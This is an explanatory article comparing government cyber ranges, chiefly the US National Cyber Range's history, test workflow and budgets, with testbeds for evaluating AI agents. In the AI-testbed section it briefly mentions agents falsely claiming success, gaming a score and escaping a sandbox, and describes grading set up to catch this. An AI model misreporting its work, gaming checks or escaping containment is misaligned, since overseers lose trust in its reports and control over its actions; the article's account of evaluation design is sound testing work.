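# Cyber ranges as precedents for publicly built AI agent testbeds

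## What is a cyber range, and how does it resemble a testbed for AI agents?

A *cyber range* is a facility that builds closed, instrumented copies of computer networks, so that people can test systems, train defenders or rehearse attacks without affecting real ones. Governments have run cyber ranges since the late 2000s, and universities and companies now run them too. In the last few years, people have also started using them to test AI agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks, such as breaking into a network, largely by themselves. Finding out what an agent can do also requires a closed network, and some governments have begun to build networks for this purpose. Over nearly twenty years, cyber ranges have had problems with cost, access, realism and upkeep, and the builders of large public testbeds for AI agents will probably face some of the same problems.

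Official definitions of a cyber range differ. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page description by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a simulated version of an organisation's network, tools and applications, with a simulated internet attached. The Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group's *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a Pentagon-sponsored glossary from 2015, defines it as a set of assets and capabilities that includes staff and procedures as well as hardware. The Department of the Air Force's *Cyberspace Range Planning and Operations* (2022) calls it an "event environment", which may contain radios, avionics and control systems as well as ordinary servers. People use the term in all of these ways, so it helps to distinguish the facility, the environment and the event.

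The *facility* is whatever stays in place from one user to the next: the building, the servers, the measuring tools and the people who know how to run them. The *environment* is the network, with its machines, data and simulated users, that the staff set up on those servers for one purpose. An *event* is one booked use of the range. The Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group divides an event into four phases. During planning, the sponsor states what it wants to find out and the staff design an environment to match. During deployment, they build the environment and check it. During execution, the attack or exercise runs and sensors record it. In the last phase, analysts work through the data and the staff *sanitise* the equipment, returning it to a known clean state.

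The boundary between facility and environment also determines which targets are legitimate. Attackers may target anything inside the environment, but not the range's own tools for steering and recording the event. These tools usually sit on separate networks so that measurement does not disturb the event. A further boundary, *isolation*, stops anything in the environment from reaching real networks or other tests. With good isolation, one facility can hold several environments at once.

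### A network of twelve machines

Suppose a water company wants to know whether an intruder who has taken over one office computer could reach the pumps. The staff of a range might build a network of twelve *nodes* to find out. A node is one machine or device in the range's network, usually a virtual one that exists only as software on a larger computer. Ten nodes copy the company's network: four office computers, a login server, a mail server, a file server, a firewall between the office and the plant, an operator's workstation and the controller that switches the pumps. The eleventh stands in for the public internet, with a few websites and outside mailboxes, and the twelfth belongs to the attacker.

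The office computers and servers in this copy are *emulated*, which means they run the same software as the originals, down to the version number. If the company's real mail program has a flaw, the copy has it too, and an attack that works on one will work on the other. The pumps and the water tank are *simulated*, which means a program models their behaviour without running real equipment, because installing a tank in a server room would be impractical. The program calculates how the water level would move each time the controller starts a pump.

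Simulation takes few resources and scales well. A program can produce the traffic of a million internet users, which no range could emulate one by one. But an intruder cannot break into any of those simulated users' machines, because they run no real software. The Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group uses the term more broadly. It counts emulation as one kind of simulation, and it calls even an exercise with real machines and real operators a "live simulation", since no actual enemy takes part. The narrower usage, which separates emulation with real software from simulation of modelled behaviour, is more useful for judging a test because it shows where an attacker could find a flaw that nobody planted.

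*Fidelity* is how closely the environment matches the real system in the respects that matter to the test. Suppose the water company's employees reuse their passwords, but the range staff give every account in the copy a long random one. A test on the copy will then give the wrong result about the pumps, even if the software matches the company's exactly. Different wallpaper on the office screens wouldn't affect the result.

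Range staff sort participants into colour-coded teams. The *red* team attacks, the *blue* team defends, and the *white* team referees. The *gray* team provides the neutral surroundings: ordinary users who send mail and browse, and the wider internet. Software can fill the gray role by generating traffic. Among the ranges covered by *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020), 67% used red and blue teams alone, and 9% used red, blue and gray.

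The colours describe territory as well as people. Under the US joint military doctrine *JP 3-12* (2018), cyberspace is blue if the United States and its partners protect it, red if an adversary owns or controls it, and gray otherwise. Control here means exclusive power to direct a machine, so an intruder with unnoticed access to one of the four office computers has not yet turned it red.

### Testing, training and research

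The same twelve machines could serve three purposes. A *test range* shows whether a system is secure. The water company does not know the weaknesses of its own network, so it brings in skilled attackers to find them. A *training range* shows whether a team is ready. The range staff plant the weaknesses themselves and watch how the company's defenders cope. A *research testbed* shows whether a method works. A researcher with a new way of spotting intruders would run it and an older method against identical attacks, and would want other researchers to be able to repeat the comparison.

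The best-documented test range is the National Cyber Range. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it, and it is now part of a complex with several sites. The complex also hosts training and mission rehearsal, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* page. For training, the US military has the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, an Army-run system that teams can use remotely. Ryan (2022), in *PEO STRI’s Persistent Cyber Training Environment Utilized During Cyber Flag 2022 Exercise*, describes a multinational exercise held on it from 20 July to 12 August 2022, with remote participants in five countries.

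According to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *SPHERE Research Infrastructure*, three universities built the SPHERE research testbed with money from the US National Science Foundation, it is open to the public, and researchers configure the hardware, software and network themselves. SPHERE succeeds DETERLab, which dates from 2004 according to USC Viterbi's *New 4-Year Construction Project To Create an Open Cybersecurity Testbed* (2023).

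American law separates testing from training. The U.S. Code's *Executive agents for cyber test and training ranges* requires the Secretary of Defense to put a senior official in charge of test ranges and to do the same for training ranges. In practice the work overlaps a good deal. In slides from 2017, the Test Resource Management Center put training at about half of what the National Cyber Range supported. Over two decades, DETERLab served 1,042 researchers and helped to teach more than 20,000 students, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute (2026). The three labels are best read as describing a range's main job.

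### AI agents and their testbeds

An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model itself only produces output, mostly text, so a surrounding program, the *scaffold*, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, repeating until the agent stops or runs out of budget. In the red role on the water company's network, an agent might check which machines it can reach, try a password on the file server, see that it was rejected and try something else. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The same model may well score higher with a better scaffold.

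An *AI agent testbed* consists of an environment in which agents act, a way to score their behaviour, and the staff who run it. Each test run has a task, a set of tools, an environment, a limit and a score. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), an example from outside security, the task is to reproduce results from a published astrophysics paper. The agent's tools let it run Python code and shell commands, read and write files, and submit an answer. The environment is a sandbox, a sealed-off space on a computer, with the datasets already in place. The limit is six hours or five million *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are the usual measure of how much computation a run uses. The score comes from grading the submission.

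Most agents in that test stopped well before the limit because they believed they had either finished or hit an insurmountable problem. Even so, the researchers expected that more time and tokens would improve some models' results. A score therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

An agent may also claim to have succeeded when it has not, so careful testers check what it changed. If the task was to send an email, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading the mail server's log instead of relying on the agent's own account. *FDE-Bench* (2026), in which agents configure the systems that software will run on, uses a stricter procedure. Its grading program collects only the files the task called for and destroys the environment the agent worked in, so stray changes there cannot help the agent. The program then applies the files to a fresh copy of the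 environment and runs checks that the agent could not see.

The same model may, by chance, succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three runs, the first figure is about 98% and the second about 42%. The first matters when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success, and the second when a company needs an agent to handle its customers' refunds correctly every time.

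Testing AI agents can take hundreds of runs. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several combinations of scaffold, model and effort setting, putting each through Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three times. One pass took 89 runs, each in its own sandbox, so every combination required 267 runs. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute builds for agents, Ghanem (2025) also describes hundreds or thousands of runs, too many for people to read through without automatic help.

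### Where the two differ

Much of this has a counterpart on a cyber range. Wiping the sandbox between runs is sanitisation on a small scale, and the automatic grader does part of the white team's job. In some customer-service tests, a second AI model plays the customer, which is equivalent to the gray role. In 2015 the Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group also allowed for software agents, mainly as background programs that imitate human users.

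In an agent testbed, the agent is the subject of the test rather than part of the simulated background. The network is known and the agent's behaviour is not, so a testbed is closer in purpose to a training range than to a test range. However, agent runs are easier to repeat than training exercises. A blue team that has fought off an attack on a water company will remember it the next time, and assembling the team is expensive. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes an Ohio exercise in the summer of 2026 that occupied the National Guard, state agencies and private companies for four days. An agent can start every run with an empty memory, and a thousand copies of it can start at once. Research testbeds fall between the two in repeatability, since a researcher can script an attack and replay it.

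At a human event, the white team can usually step in and change the scenario when something is wrong, but an error in an agent's task repeats in every run until somebody reads the records. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench in which a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place, so a competent agent could fail. The company's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. In another case, one of Anthropic's models was asked to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

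| | Cyber range event | AI agent testbed |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | Security testers, military or company teams, researchers | AI developers, government institutes, researchers |
| **Length of use** | Days to weeks, plus planning | Minutes to hours per run |
| **Repeated runs** | One or a few with people; more if scripted | Hundreds or thousands, many in parallel |
| **Measured** | Weaknesses of a system, readiness of a team, or merit of a method | How often an agent succeeds, how far it gets and how it behaves |
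| **What could go wrong** | Malware or secret data escapes; the copy differs from the real network where it matters | The agent gets out of its sandbox or games the score; one faulty task spoils every run |

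## How was the National Cyber Range built, and how does a test run on it?

The National Cyber Range began as a research project on how to test faster. In 2008 the Bush administration launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a large and mostly secret effort to protect American networks. Congress ordered DARPA to build a test range for the initiative (Shachtman, *Pentagon Wants Cyberwar Range*, 2008). DARPA develops technology and then passes it on, so it planned to give the range to another agency once the range worked.

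The United States already had cyber ranges. One, at the military's Joint Forces Command, had run since 2006 and handled more than 100 experiments a year, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010). But running tests took a lot of manual work. VanPutte, DARPA's manager for the programme, described ranges in his 2009 slides, *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*, where staff configured machines by hand, customers had to bring everything they needed, and only one test could run at a time. Testers booked months ahead. Some had to modify the system they were testing to make it work on the range, which undermined the purpose of the test. VanPutte explained in AFCEA's *Defense Researchers Developing National Cyber Test Range* that building the network for a test could take weeks or months.

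He wanted a scientific instrument for security researchers, who he argued had nothing comparable to biologists' microscopes or physicists' particle accelerators. His slides also distinguished research ranges from operational ones, which check whether a finished product meets its requirements. A research range has to cope with unstable prototypes and return to a clean state quickly so that the researcher can try again.

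### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its request for proposals in May 2008. Contractors would have to turn a set of network diagrams and configuration files into a working 10,000-node test in under two hours. They would also have 15 minutes to restore a used node and an hour to reconfigure the whole range, according to a list of targets on the blog djtechnocrat (2009). A test director would lay out the network by dragging and dropping its parts on a screen. VanPutte told Route Fifty that fully automating both the equipment and the testing was probably the biggest technical objective.

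DARPA also asked for software users, or "replicants", on every node. Without users, a network is a poor place to test an attack or a defence, because nobody opens infected attachments and any activity reveals the intruder. The replicants had to work the keyboard and mouse, use all the common desktop programs, log in with identity cards and change their behaviour when the network slowed down or came under attack. DARPA wanted them to do this without explicit scripts and to show "human-level behavior on 80% of all events". The passages that Shachtman quotes include no test for human-level behaviour, so it is hard to see how anyone could have judged whether a contractor met that target.

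VanPutte wanted to be able to run a test faster than real time, to get results sooner, or slower, to study what was happening. He also wanted to hand over a machine and get back a virtual copy, faithful to all its hardware, within four hours, which he admitted was very hard. DARPA also wanted a portable software toolkit that the government could give to anyone it authorised to run cyber tests, according to Computerwoche's *Pentagon building Internet simulator to practice cyberwar*.

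### From seven designs to one prototype

In January 2009, DARPA hired seven contractors to draw up engineering plans over eight months (DARPA, 2009). They were BAE Systems, General Dynamics, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Science Applications International Corporation and SPARTA. Each led a team of companies, universities and government laboratories.

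The teams could build on academic work. SPARTA's team included the Californian researchers behind the DETER testbed, according to USC Viterbi's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range* (2009). DETER used Emulab, a University of Utah program for setting up experimental networks. Utah was on SPARTA's team and also on APL's, whose members are listed in Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Selected to Help Engineer National Cyber Range*.

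In early 2010 DARPA narrowed the field to Lockheed Martin and APL, which would each build a prototype for DARPA to evaluate. This meant paying for two systems, but it let DARPA compare working ranges instead of plans. Some of the software was useful before either prototype was finished. During fiscal year 2010, DARPA passed range automation tools to the Air Force and Special Operations Command, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), part of its yearly budget request.

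VanPutte's timetable allowed up to two years after the prototypes for building the full range, but that phase seems never to have happened. In June 2011, Silicon Republic's *DARPA working on US$130m 'virtual firing range'* (2011) reported that DARPA would select one company to operate a prototype for a year. The company was evidently Lockheed Martin, since Tamburello (2016), in *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range*, places the range's computers at its site in Orlando, Florida. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* (2012) reports that the prototype was finished in fiscal 2011, that experiments on it were planned for 2012, and that the budget was shrinking, partly because of delays. It lists no construction phase, so DARPA most likely handed over the prototype.

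During the trial year, several Pentagon organisations used the range for seven large experiments, according to DARPA's announcement, *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). Meanwhile, DARPA was looking for an owner for the range. In 2010 VanPutte had thought it might leave the Defense Department altogether. By early 2012 the plan was to give it to US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, but in October 2012 it went to the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities. DARPA had conceived the range as a tool for researchers, but much of its work became testing weapon systems and training military teams.

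Slides from the National Cyber Range (2017) list four hard problems that DARPA set: automation, sanitisation, emulating complex networks, and running tests at several secrecy levels at once. The range has working solutions to all four. DARPA's more ambitious requests were less successful, or at least appear less often in official descriptions.

| DARPA's request, 2008–2010 | The range in official descriptions, 2012–2017 |
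|---|---|
| Several tests at once, at different secrecy levels | Four at once, later eight |
| A 10,000-node test built in under two hours | Tens of thousands of nodes; timelines of hours or days |
| Used nodes restored in 15 minutes | Sanitisation to a known clean state, with no time given |
| Simulated users who behave like humans on 80% of events | Custom traffic generation, with no success rate given |
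| A virtual copy of a machine within four hours | Customers can connect their own equipment |
| Test time faster or slower than real time | No mention |

### The four components

The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, a web page from about 2015, divides the range into a secure facility, a security architecture, software tools and staff.

The facility has test rooms where customers can work on secret systems. It also has a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so staff can test wireless equipment without transmitting outside it. The security architecture isolates tests from each other, so a secret test and an unclassified one can run at the same time. Software tools help staff specify, build and check an environment, record what happens in it, and wipe it afterwards.

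The staff include specialists in attack, defence, testing and software. Tamburello, then the range's deputy director, distinguishes several levels of service a range can offer. At the lowest, customers get secure computers, storage and network connections and do the rest themselves. At the highest, the staff design the test, run it, attack the system if necessary and analyse the results. He found that most customers needed the full service. An office that buys aircraft, for example, has aircraft engineers but may have nobody who knows how to plan a cyberattack.

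### A drone's ground station meets a red team

The customer owns the data from an event and decides whether anyone else may see them. Public records therefore contain more information about which systems were tested on the range than about the results. The systems tested in fiscal 2016 included the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft and the MQ-4C Triton drone, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017).

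Suppose the Navy is buying a ground station for a new patrol drone. The office in charge of the purchase wants to know whether an intruder on a base's ordinary office network could reach the software that sends the drone its route. Having a red team attack a real base might interrupt flights, damage equipment or reveal a weakness to somebody who is watching, so the office books the range instead. The event goes through six stages: defining the test, allocating resources, configuring the hardware, configuring the software, running the test and sanitising the equipment.

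**Defining the test.** The Test Resource Management Center assigns a test director, who meets the Navy's engineers several times to decide what the test should cover. They may begin with a *cyber table top*, a wargame that needs no computers. Participants discuss possible attacks and their effects on the mission, then sort the threats into those they must test, those that need more analysis and those that pose too little risk to test. Here they might decide to test an attack that uses a stolen maintenance password and to ignore an attack on the base's payroll.

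The meetings produce a test specification, which fixes the machines, software and connections in the environment. The team must also decide what to measure. For the drone, the red team might win if it changes one point on the route without the operator noticing. PEO STRI's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017), a draft contract from the US Army's simulation and training office, calls for two documents before an event. One is a report on the approach, schedule and main risks. The other is a detailed plan with the goals, measurements, data analysis method and configuration of every part of the environment.

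Range staff then allocate part of the range to the event. The drone test might need 600 nodes: 500 for the base's office network, 60 for a small internet, and 40 for the ground station and its communications.

APL's prototype illustrates how software can do this job, although DARPA did not keep it. Rosenstein and Corvese's *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* describes a program that tracked every piece of equipment as available, assigned or resetting. The program grouped the equipment assigned to an experiment into a *container*, which belonged to that experiment alone. It could then rearrange the container, return pieces that the experiment no longer needed and finally dissolve the container.

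The machines then need the right physical connections. APL's program made these by operating a switch, whereas on an older range a technician might have moved cables. For each request, the program filled in a fixed template for that type of task to produce a list of small steps, including security checks, and carried them out in order. This also left a log, so engineers could see how far a task had got if something failed.

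Staff still have to handle unusual equipment themselves. For example, the Navy might bring the ground station's actual mission computer because nobody has a trustworthy virtual copy. The range can accept such equipment as a "black box" without a new security approval for the whole facility. If equipment is too large or too valuable to move, staff can connect to it in its own laboratory over dedicated military networks.

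**Configuring the software.** The nodes now get their operating systems, applications, accounts and data. Staff add simulated users and the sensors that will record the attack. Automated checks then confirm that the environment matches the specification, because mistakes are easy to miss later. For example, if a firewall in the copy blocks a connection that the real base allows, the red team could fail in the test with an attack that would work on the base.

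Staff can take much of this from a library of material from earlier events. They can probably reuse an office network, since most are similar, and an imitation internet with web and mail servers. The drone's radio link is less likely to be in the library, and an engineer may have to write software for it from scratch. Aircraft in general present this problem because many of their parts communicate over wiring that does not use internet protocols. In 2017 the range's staff were still working with the Navy on an environment that could represent two common types of this wiring.

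When the environment is ready, staff declare the range "hot" and the red team starts on one of the office computers. Navy operators send the drone its routes, as they would on a normal day, while defenders watch for intruders. Tamburello recommends including the military teams that would defend the system in practice, since a test without them leaves out part of the defence.

Suppose the red team discovers on the second day that a maintenance account has the same password on the office network and the ground station. The team gets in and moves a point on the route without the operator noticing. The engineers change the password, and the red team tries again from the same starting point. On a live base, the network would have changed in many other ways by the second attempt, and the defenders would be on high alert.

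After the event, staff store the data for the customer or delete them. They wipe every range machine, including any that the red team infected, so that the next customer can use it. A quick report gives the Navy the main results. A longer one describes the environment as staff actually built it, explains the findings and records lessons for the range. The customer then fills in a survey.

### What the automation saved

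The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which operates the range, says its tools cut event timelines from weeks or months to hours or days. It does not break this down by stage, so it is unclear which work it counts. The claim best fits the technical work in the middle of the process, which VanPutte complained in 2009 took weeks and months. It can hardly include the meetings at which the Navy and the test director agree on what a ground station should withstand.

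The number of events provides a rough check on the claim. In fiscal 2016, staff supported 58 events between October 2015 and mid-August, when they stopped to replace equipment. The range could hold four events at a time, so if it was always full, each event had a place for about three weeks on average, including set-up and clean-up. The range ran at 125% of its original capacity that year, which might raise the average to four weeks. Staff could not have spent months building each environment on the range's machines, but they could have spent a week or two. The count therefore supports the weaker half of the claim better than the stronger half.

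Automation also makes it easier to rebuild the same environment. A person who configures 600 machines by hand will probably make a few different mistakes each time, whereas software that works from a specification will repeat its mistakes exactly, which makes them easier to find.

The range still needs expensive people. In the drone test, they are probably busiest before the machines start and after they stop. They have to choose the threats, understand an unfamiliar weapon system, write software for the radio link and work out from the recordings why the operator missed the change. Most of that work is new for each customer. An AI agent testbed can spread the cost of planning a task over many runs, but a weapon system may be tested at the range only a few times.

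### Why a node count says little about quality

In about 2015, the range could hold up to 40,000 nodes and four events at once. After the refit in late 2016, it could hold about 250,000 virtual nodes and eight events at once. PEO STRI's draft contract sets the same eight-event limit for each site in the larger complex the Pentagon was then planning.

These figures are maximums, and they grew faster than the equipment did. The maximum number of nodes rose slightly more than sixfold, while the refit multiplied computing assets by five and the capacity of the main storage network by three, according to slides from the National Cyber Range. If these figures are comparable, a full range had about a fifth less computing power per node after the refit than before, and about half the storage. But the staff may have changed what they counted as a node, which is a good reason not to read much into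 the total.

An idle, empty virtual machine counts as one node, and so does a busy mail server with years of messages and hundreds of users. Variety also matters, because ten thousand identical office computers have identical flaws. An attacker who can break into one can break into all of them, so the other 9,999 add little to a test of the attacker's skill. A real organisation has a mix of machines, including old ones that nobody updated, a forgotten printer and a server that one employee set up years ago.

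Some tests need many machines. A worm that spreads well among twenty machines may overload a network of twenty thousand with its own traffic, and a monitoring tool that works in a small office may be overwhelmed by alerts at a large company. A cyber-warfare specialist quoted in *DARPA Unveils Cyber Warfare Range* worried about tools that had worked against five computers in a laboratory and would have to work against five million. But he also said fidelity has many dimensions, including the types of nodes and how they connect.

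VanPutte's slides describe this as a trade-off on the ranges of his day between the realism of physical equipment and the scale of emulation. DARPA wanted large mixtures of both, and the range can combine a customer's real hardware with thousands of virtual machines. Someone still has to decide where to use the real hardware. In the drone test, the result depends mostly on the 40 nodes around the ground station. If the imitation radio link accepts commands that the real one would reject, the Navy learns nothing about its drone from the red team's success, even if the range adds another 200,000 office computers.

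## What does a government cyber range cost to build and run?

DARPA awarded roughly $100 million in contracts to design, build and try out the National Cyber Range. By 2016 the Pentagon was spending about $20 million a year to run it, and in 2017 it planned to spend another $206 million on similar ranges at other sites. Adding these figures together would not give the cost of a range, because some cover work that DARPA discarded, and the same dollar can appear twice, once in a budget and again in the contract that the budget pays for.

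The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so the older figures would be higher in 2025 dollars. The US federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2016 ran from October 2015 to September 2016.

### Building the first range

The seven design contracts of January 2009 were worth about $30 million together. In 2010 DARPA awarded Lockheed Martin $30.8 million and APL $24.8 million to build their prototypes. It then gave Lockheed Martin another $10.8 million for the trial year. According to Defense Daily, that money was for operating and testing the prototype, stabilizing its hardware and software, and preparing the handover to a new owner, so part of it was an operating cost. The contracts total about $96 million.

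Silicon Republic's 2011 headline put the price at $130 million. The contracts don't cover DARPA's own staff or any outside experts who judged the prototypes, which may explain some of the difference. The headline figure may also include money that DARPA planned to spend but never did, since the programme's budget was shrinking by 2012. Both figures may exclude the cost of a building, because the range's computers were at a Lockheed Martin site.

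More than half of the $96 million paid for the design studies and APL's prototype, which DARPA did not keep. Lockheed Martin's prototype and trial year cost $41.6 million. That figure is probably a better guide than the $96 million to the price of a second range, because its builders would already know which design worked. The cost of a first range also includes the competition.

### Running it

The range had no regular budget when the Test Resource Management Center took it over in October 2012. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the money for fiscal 2013 came from DARPA, the Pentagon's operational testing office, its research and engineering office, and the centre's own investment programmes. A budget line for running the range, labelled "sustainment", began in fiscal 2014. It provided $10.0 million that year, $10.3 million in fiscal 2015, and $19.7 million in fiscal 2016.

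Staff supported 58 events in fiscal 2016, so the average is easy to work out:

$19.652 million ÷ 58 events ≈ $339,000 per event

The same division for fiscal 2014, when staff supported 20 events, gives $500,000 per event. That is a third less than two years earlier, but the events had also become much shorter, which may explain the drop.

Staff used 82% of the range's capacity in fiscal 2014. If capacity means places for events, four places in use for 82% of the year come to about 171 weeks of use, or an average of about eight and a half weeks for each of the 20 events. By fiscal 2016 the average had fallen to a little under four weeks, and total use had risen to about 225 weeks. Dividing each year's budget by its weeks of use gives about $59,000 a week in 2014 and $87,000 in 2016, so the cost per week rose by about half even though the cost per event fell.

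The 2016 budget probably paid for some of that year's new computers as well as for running events. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists the refit among the year's accomplishments under sustainment funding. Because the computers would last for years, including their purchase in the average would make a week look more expensive than it was.

Events also vary widely in size. The plans for fiscal 2016 included a monthly training event called Cyber Knight, a monthly event for the operational testing office, and two rounds of Cyber Flag, a large military exercise. If all of these took place, they made up 26 of the 58 events. A monthly event can probably reuse most of its environment, while a first test of a drone's ground station needs a new one. If eight large events had used half of the range's resources in 2016 and the other 50 had shared the rest, each large event would have cost about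 $1.2 million and each small one about $197,000, with none close to the $339,000 average.

The average also leaves out several costs:

- **Construction.** If the Pentagon spread the $96 million over ten years, at 58 events a year, it would add about $166,000 to each event. The average would then be about $505,000.
- **The users' own costs.** An office that tests an aircraft has to pay its own engineers while they help to plan the event, and it may have to supply equipment.
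- **Military pay.** Uniformed staff and participants draw their salaries from a different part of the defence budget. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft spending bill, military pay has a title of its own, separate from research and testing.
- **Connections to other sites.** A neighbouring budget line paid $19.9 million in fiscal 2016 for networks that link test sites, and supported 70 events of its own. Some of these had the same names as the range's customers, including the Triton drone and Cyber Flag, so one exercise may have drawn on both budgets.

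An average of this kind would be even less useful for an AI agent testbed, where one customer may want a single long run and another thousands of short ones. The annual budget is a better guide because a range has to keep its staff, security approvals and equipment whether 20 teams book it or 58.

### Copying it

The Pentagon wanted a second range almost as soon as the first had a regular budget. In February 2015, the Office of the Secretary of Defense planned to start buying more capacity in fiscal 2016, enough to replicate the range and, with newer hardware, exceed it. Staff had used 98% of the range's capacity in the second half of 2014. The refit in late 2016 provided some of the extra capacity at the existing site.

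A larger plan followed in May 2017. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed expansion money for each of the next five fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Planned expansion money |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $56.1 million |
| 2019 | $51.1 million |
| 2020 | $47.9 million |
| 2021 | $30.2 million |
| 2022 | $20.8 million |
| **Total** | **$206.1 million** |

The Test Resource Management Center and the armed services had identified five candidate sites. They looked for places that weapons programmes could reach easily and that had enough power, network connections and qualified workers nearby. The Pentagon expected to have "well over four times" the capacity of the existing range after the expansion.

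The $206 million plan comes to about $41 million for each of five sites, almost exactly what DARPA paid Lockheed Martin for the prototype and its trial year. The new sites would be larger, with room for eight events each instead of the original four. But the $206 million also covered the first work on an Air Force range for aircraft electronics and studies of how to host exceptionally large exercises.

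The true total was probably also higher. The plan shows no expansion money for fiscal 2017, although it describes a decision to increase funding that year so building could begin. The budget for linking test sites was set to rise from $19.9 million in 2016 to $66.3 million in 2017, then fall to $15.0 million. Some of that one-year increase was most likely early expansion money under another heading.

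The new sites took a long time. Building was supposed to begin in fiscal 2017, and the planned funding ran until September 2022. HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, a budget summary from a company that collects American government spending data, describes plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026 to reach full operational capability at two Navy sites, the Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic in Charleston, South Carolina, and the air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. A third site, Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, was to reach initial operational capability, when users can start to rely on a system that is not yet finished.

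| | Plan of May 2017 | Plans for fiscal 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | Five candidates | Charleston, Patuxent River and Eglin |
| **Status** | Building begins in fiscal 2017; equipment, security approval and hiring follow in 2018 | Full capability due at two sites, initial capability at the third |
| **Money** | Expansion funding ends in fiscal 2022 | Expansion continues |

Charleston and Patuxent River were about three years late, measured from the end of the planned funding, and Eglin was further behind. The delay may have mattered less than it appears, because a site can host events before it reaches full capability. Even so, DARPA took about four and a half years to go from its request for proposals to handing over a working range. The copies took about twice as long, measured from the planned start of building, although the design already existed.

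A shortage of money does not seem to explain the delay. Between fiscal 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon planned to spend $420 million on the wider budget line that contains the range and, according to HigherGov's figures, spent $412 million, or 98%. Officials could have moved money from the new sites to other projects within that line, but funding for the line as a whole did not collapse. Under the 2017 plan, each site needed computers, remote connections, contracts, staff and approval from the Defense Intelligence Agency before it could handle secret work, and a problem with any of these could have delayed the rest.

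In 2019, the Pentagon also signed a support contract worth $93 million. This amount should not be added to the $206 million, because the Pentagon pays its contractors out of its budget lines. It is also not the price of a range. If the contract ran for five years, for example, it would come to about $19 million a year, close to what the Pentagon was already spending to run the first site.

### Separating the range from the rest of the budget

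The range's funding is part of a larger budget line, the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability. According to HigherGov, this line grew from $27.5 million in fiscal 2014 to a request of $210.9 million for fiscal 2026. Much of that money goes to things other than the range, so the nearly eightfold increase doesn't measure how much the range's own cost has grown.

The budget line also pays for the secure networks that connect laboratories and test sites, which grew from four sites in 2007 to well over 100 by the end of fiscal 2016. More recent plans include cloud storage, software for analysing test data, and a system for joint experiments at military commands. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, says the same programme also builds networks for exercises held outside the test ranges.

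For some years, the official budget documents separate the range from these other projects:

| Fiscal year | Whole line | Running the range | Expanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $27.5 million | $10.0 million | None listed |
| 2016 | $39.5 million | $19.7 million | None listed |
| 2017 (planned) | $87.1 million | $20.8 million | None listed |
| 2018 (requested) | $91.1 million | $20.0 million | $56.1 million |
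| 2022 (planned in 2017) | $80.8 million | $35.0 million | $20.8 million |
| 2025 (actual) | $192.3 million | Not separated | Not separated |
| 2026 (enacted, with extra money) | $439.7 million | Not separated | Not separated |
| 2027 (requested) | $234.7 million | Not separated | Not separated |

Running the range took 36% of the budget line in 2014 and 50% in 2016. In the 2018 request it took 22%, or 84% with the expansion included. Applying the 2018 percentages to the 2027 request would put the range's share between $52 million and $196 million, which is too wide a span to be much help. The latest official figure for running the range alone is the $35 million that the Pentagon planned in 2017 for fiscal 2022.

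The totals for recent years come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the yearly list of research and testing budgets from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). For 2026, Congress approved $189.7 million in the ordinary budget, about $21 million less than the request. The department also planned to spend $250 million from Public Law 119-21, a separate budget law passed in 2025, but the list does not show how much of the $250 million the ranges would receive. The 2027 figure is a request, because the Senate committee's bill was still a draft in November 2026.

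The 2017 plan gives some idea of how running costs change as a range grows. Operating money was due to rise from $20 million in 2018 to $35 million in 2022, while capacity more than quadrupled. On paper, that cuts the operating cost per unit of capacity by more than half. But the expansion budget also covered hiring staff for the new sites, so it may have included some of their running costs. The two budgets for 2022 total $55.8 million, for at least four times the capacity. That would still be a saving per unit, though a smaller one, and the delays make it doubtful that the Pentagon achieved it on schedule.

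### A training range with its own budget

The Persistent Cyber Training Environment's costs are easier to track because it has its own budget line. According to the Department of War, it cost $149.1 million in fiscal 2025. Congress approved $125.0 million for 2026, and the department requested $120.8 million for 2027. Without adjusting for inflation, the 2025 cost was more than seven times the cost of running the National Cyber Range in 2016.

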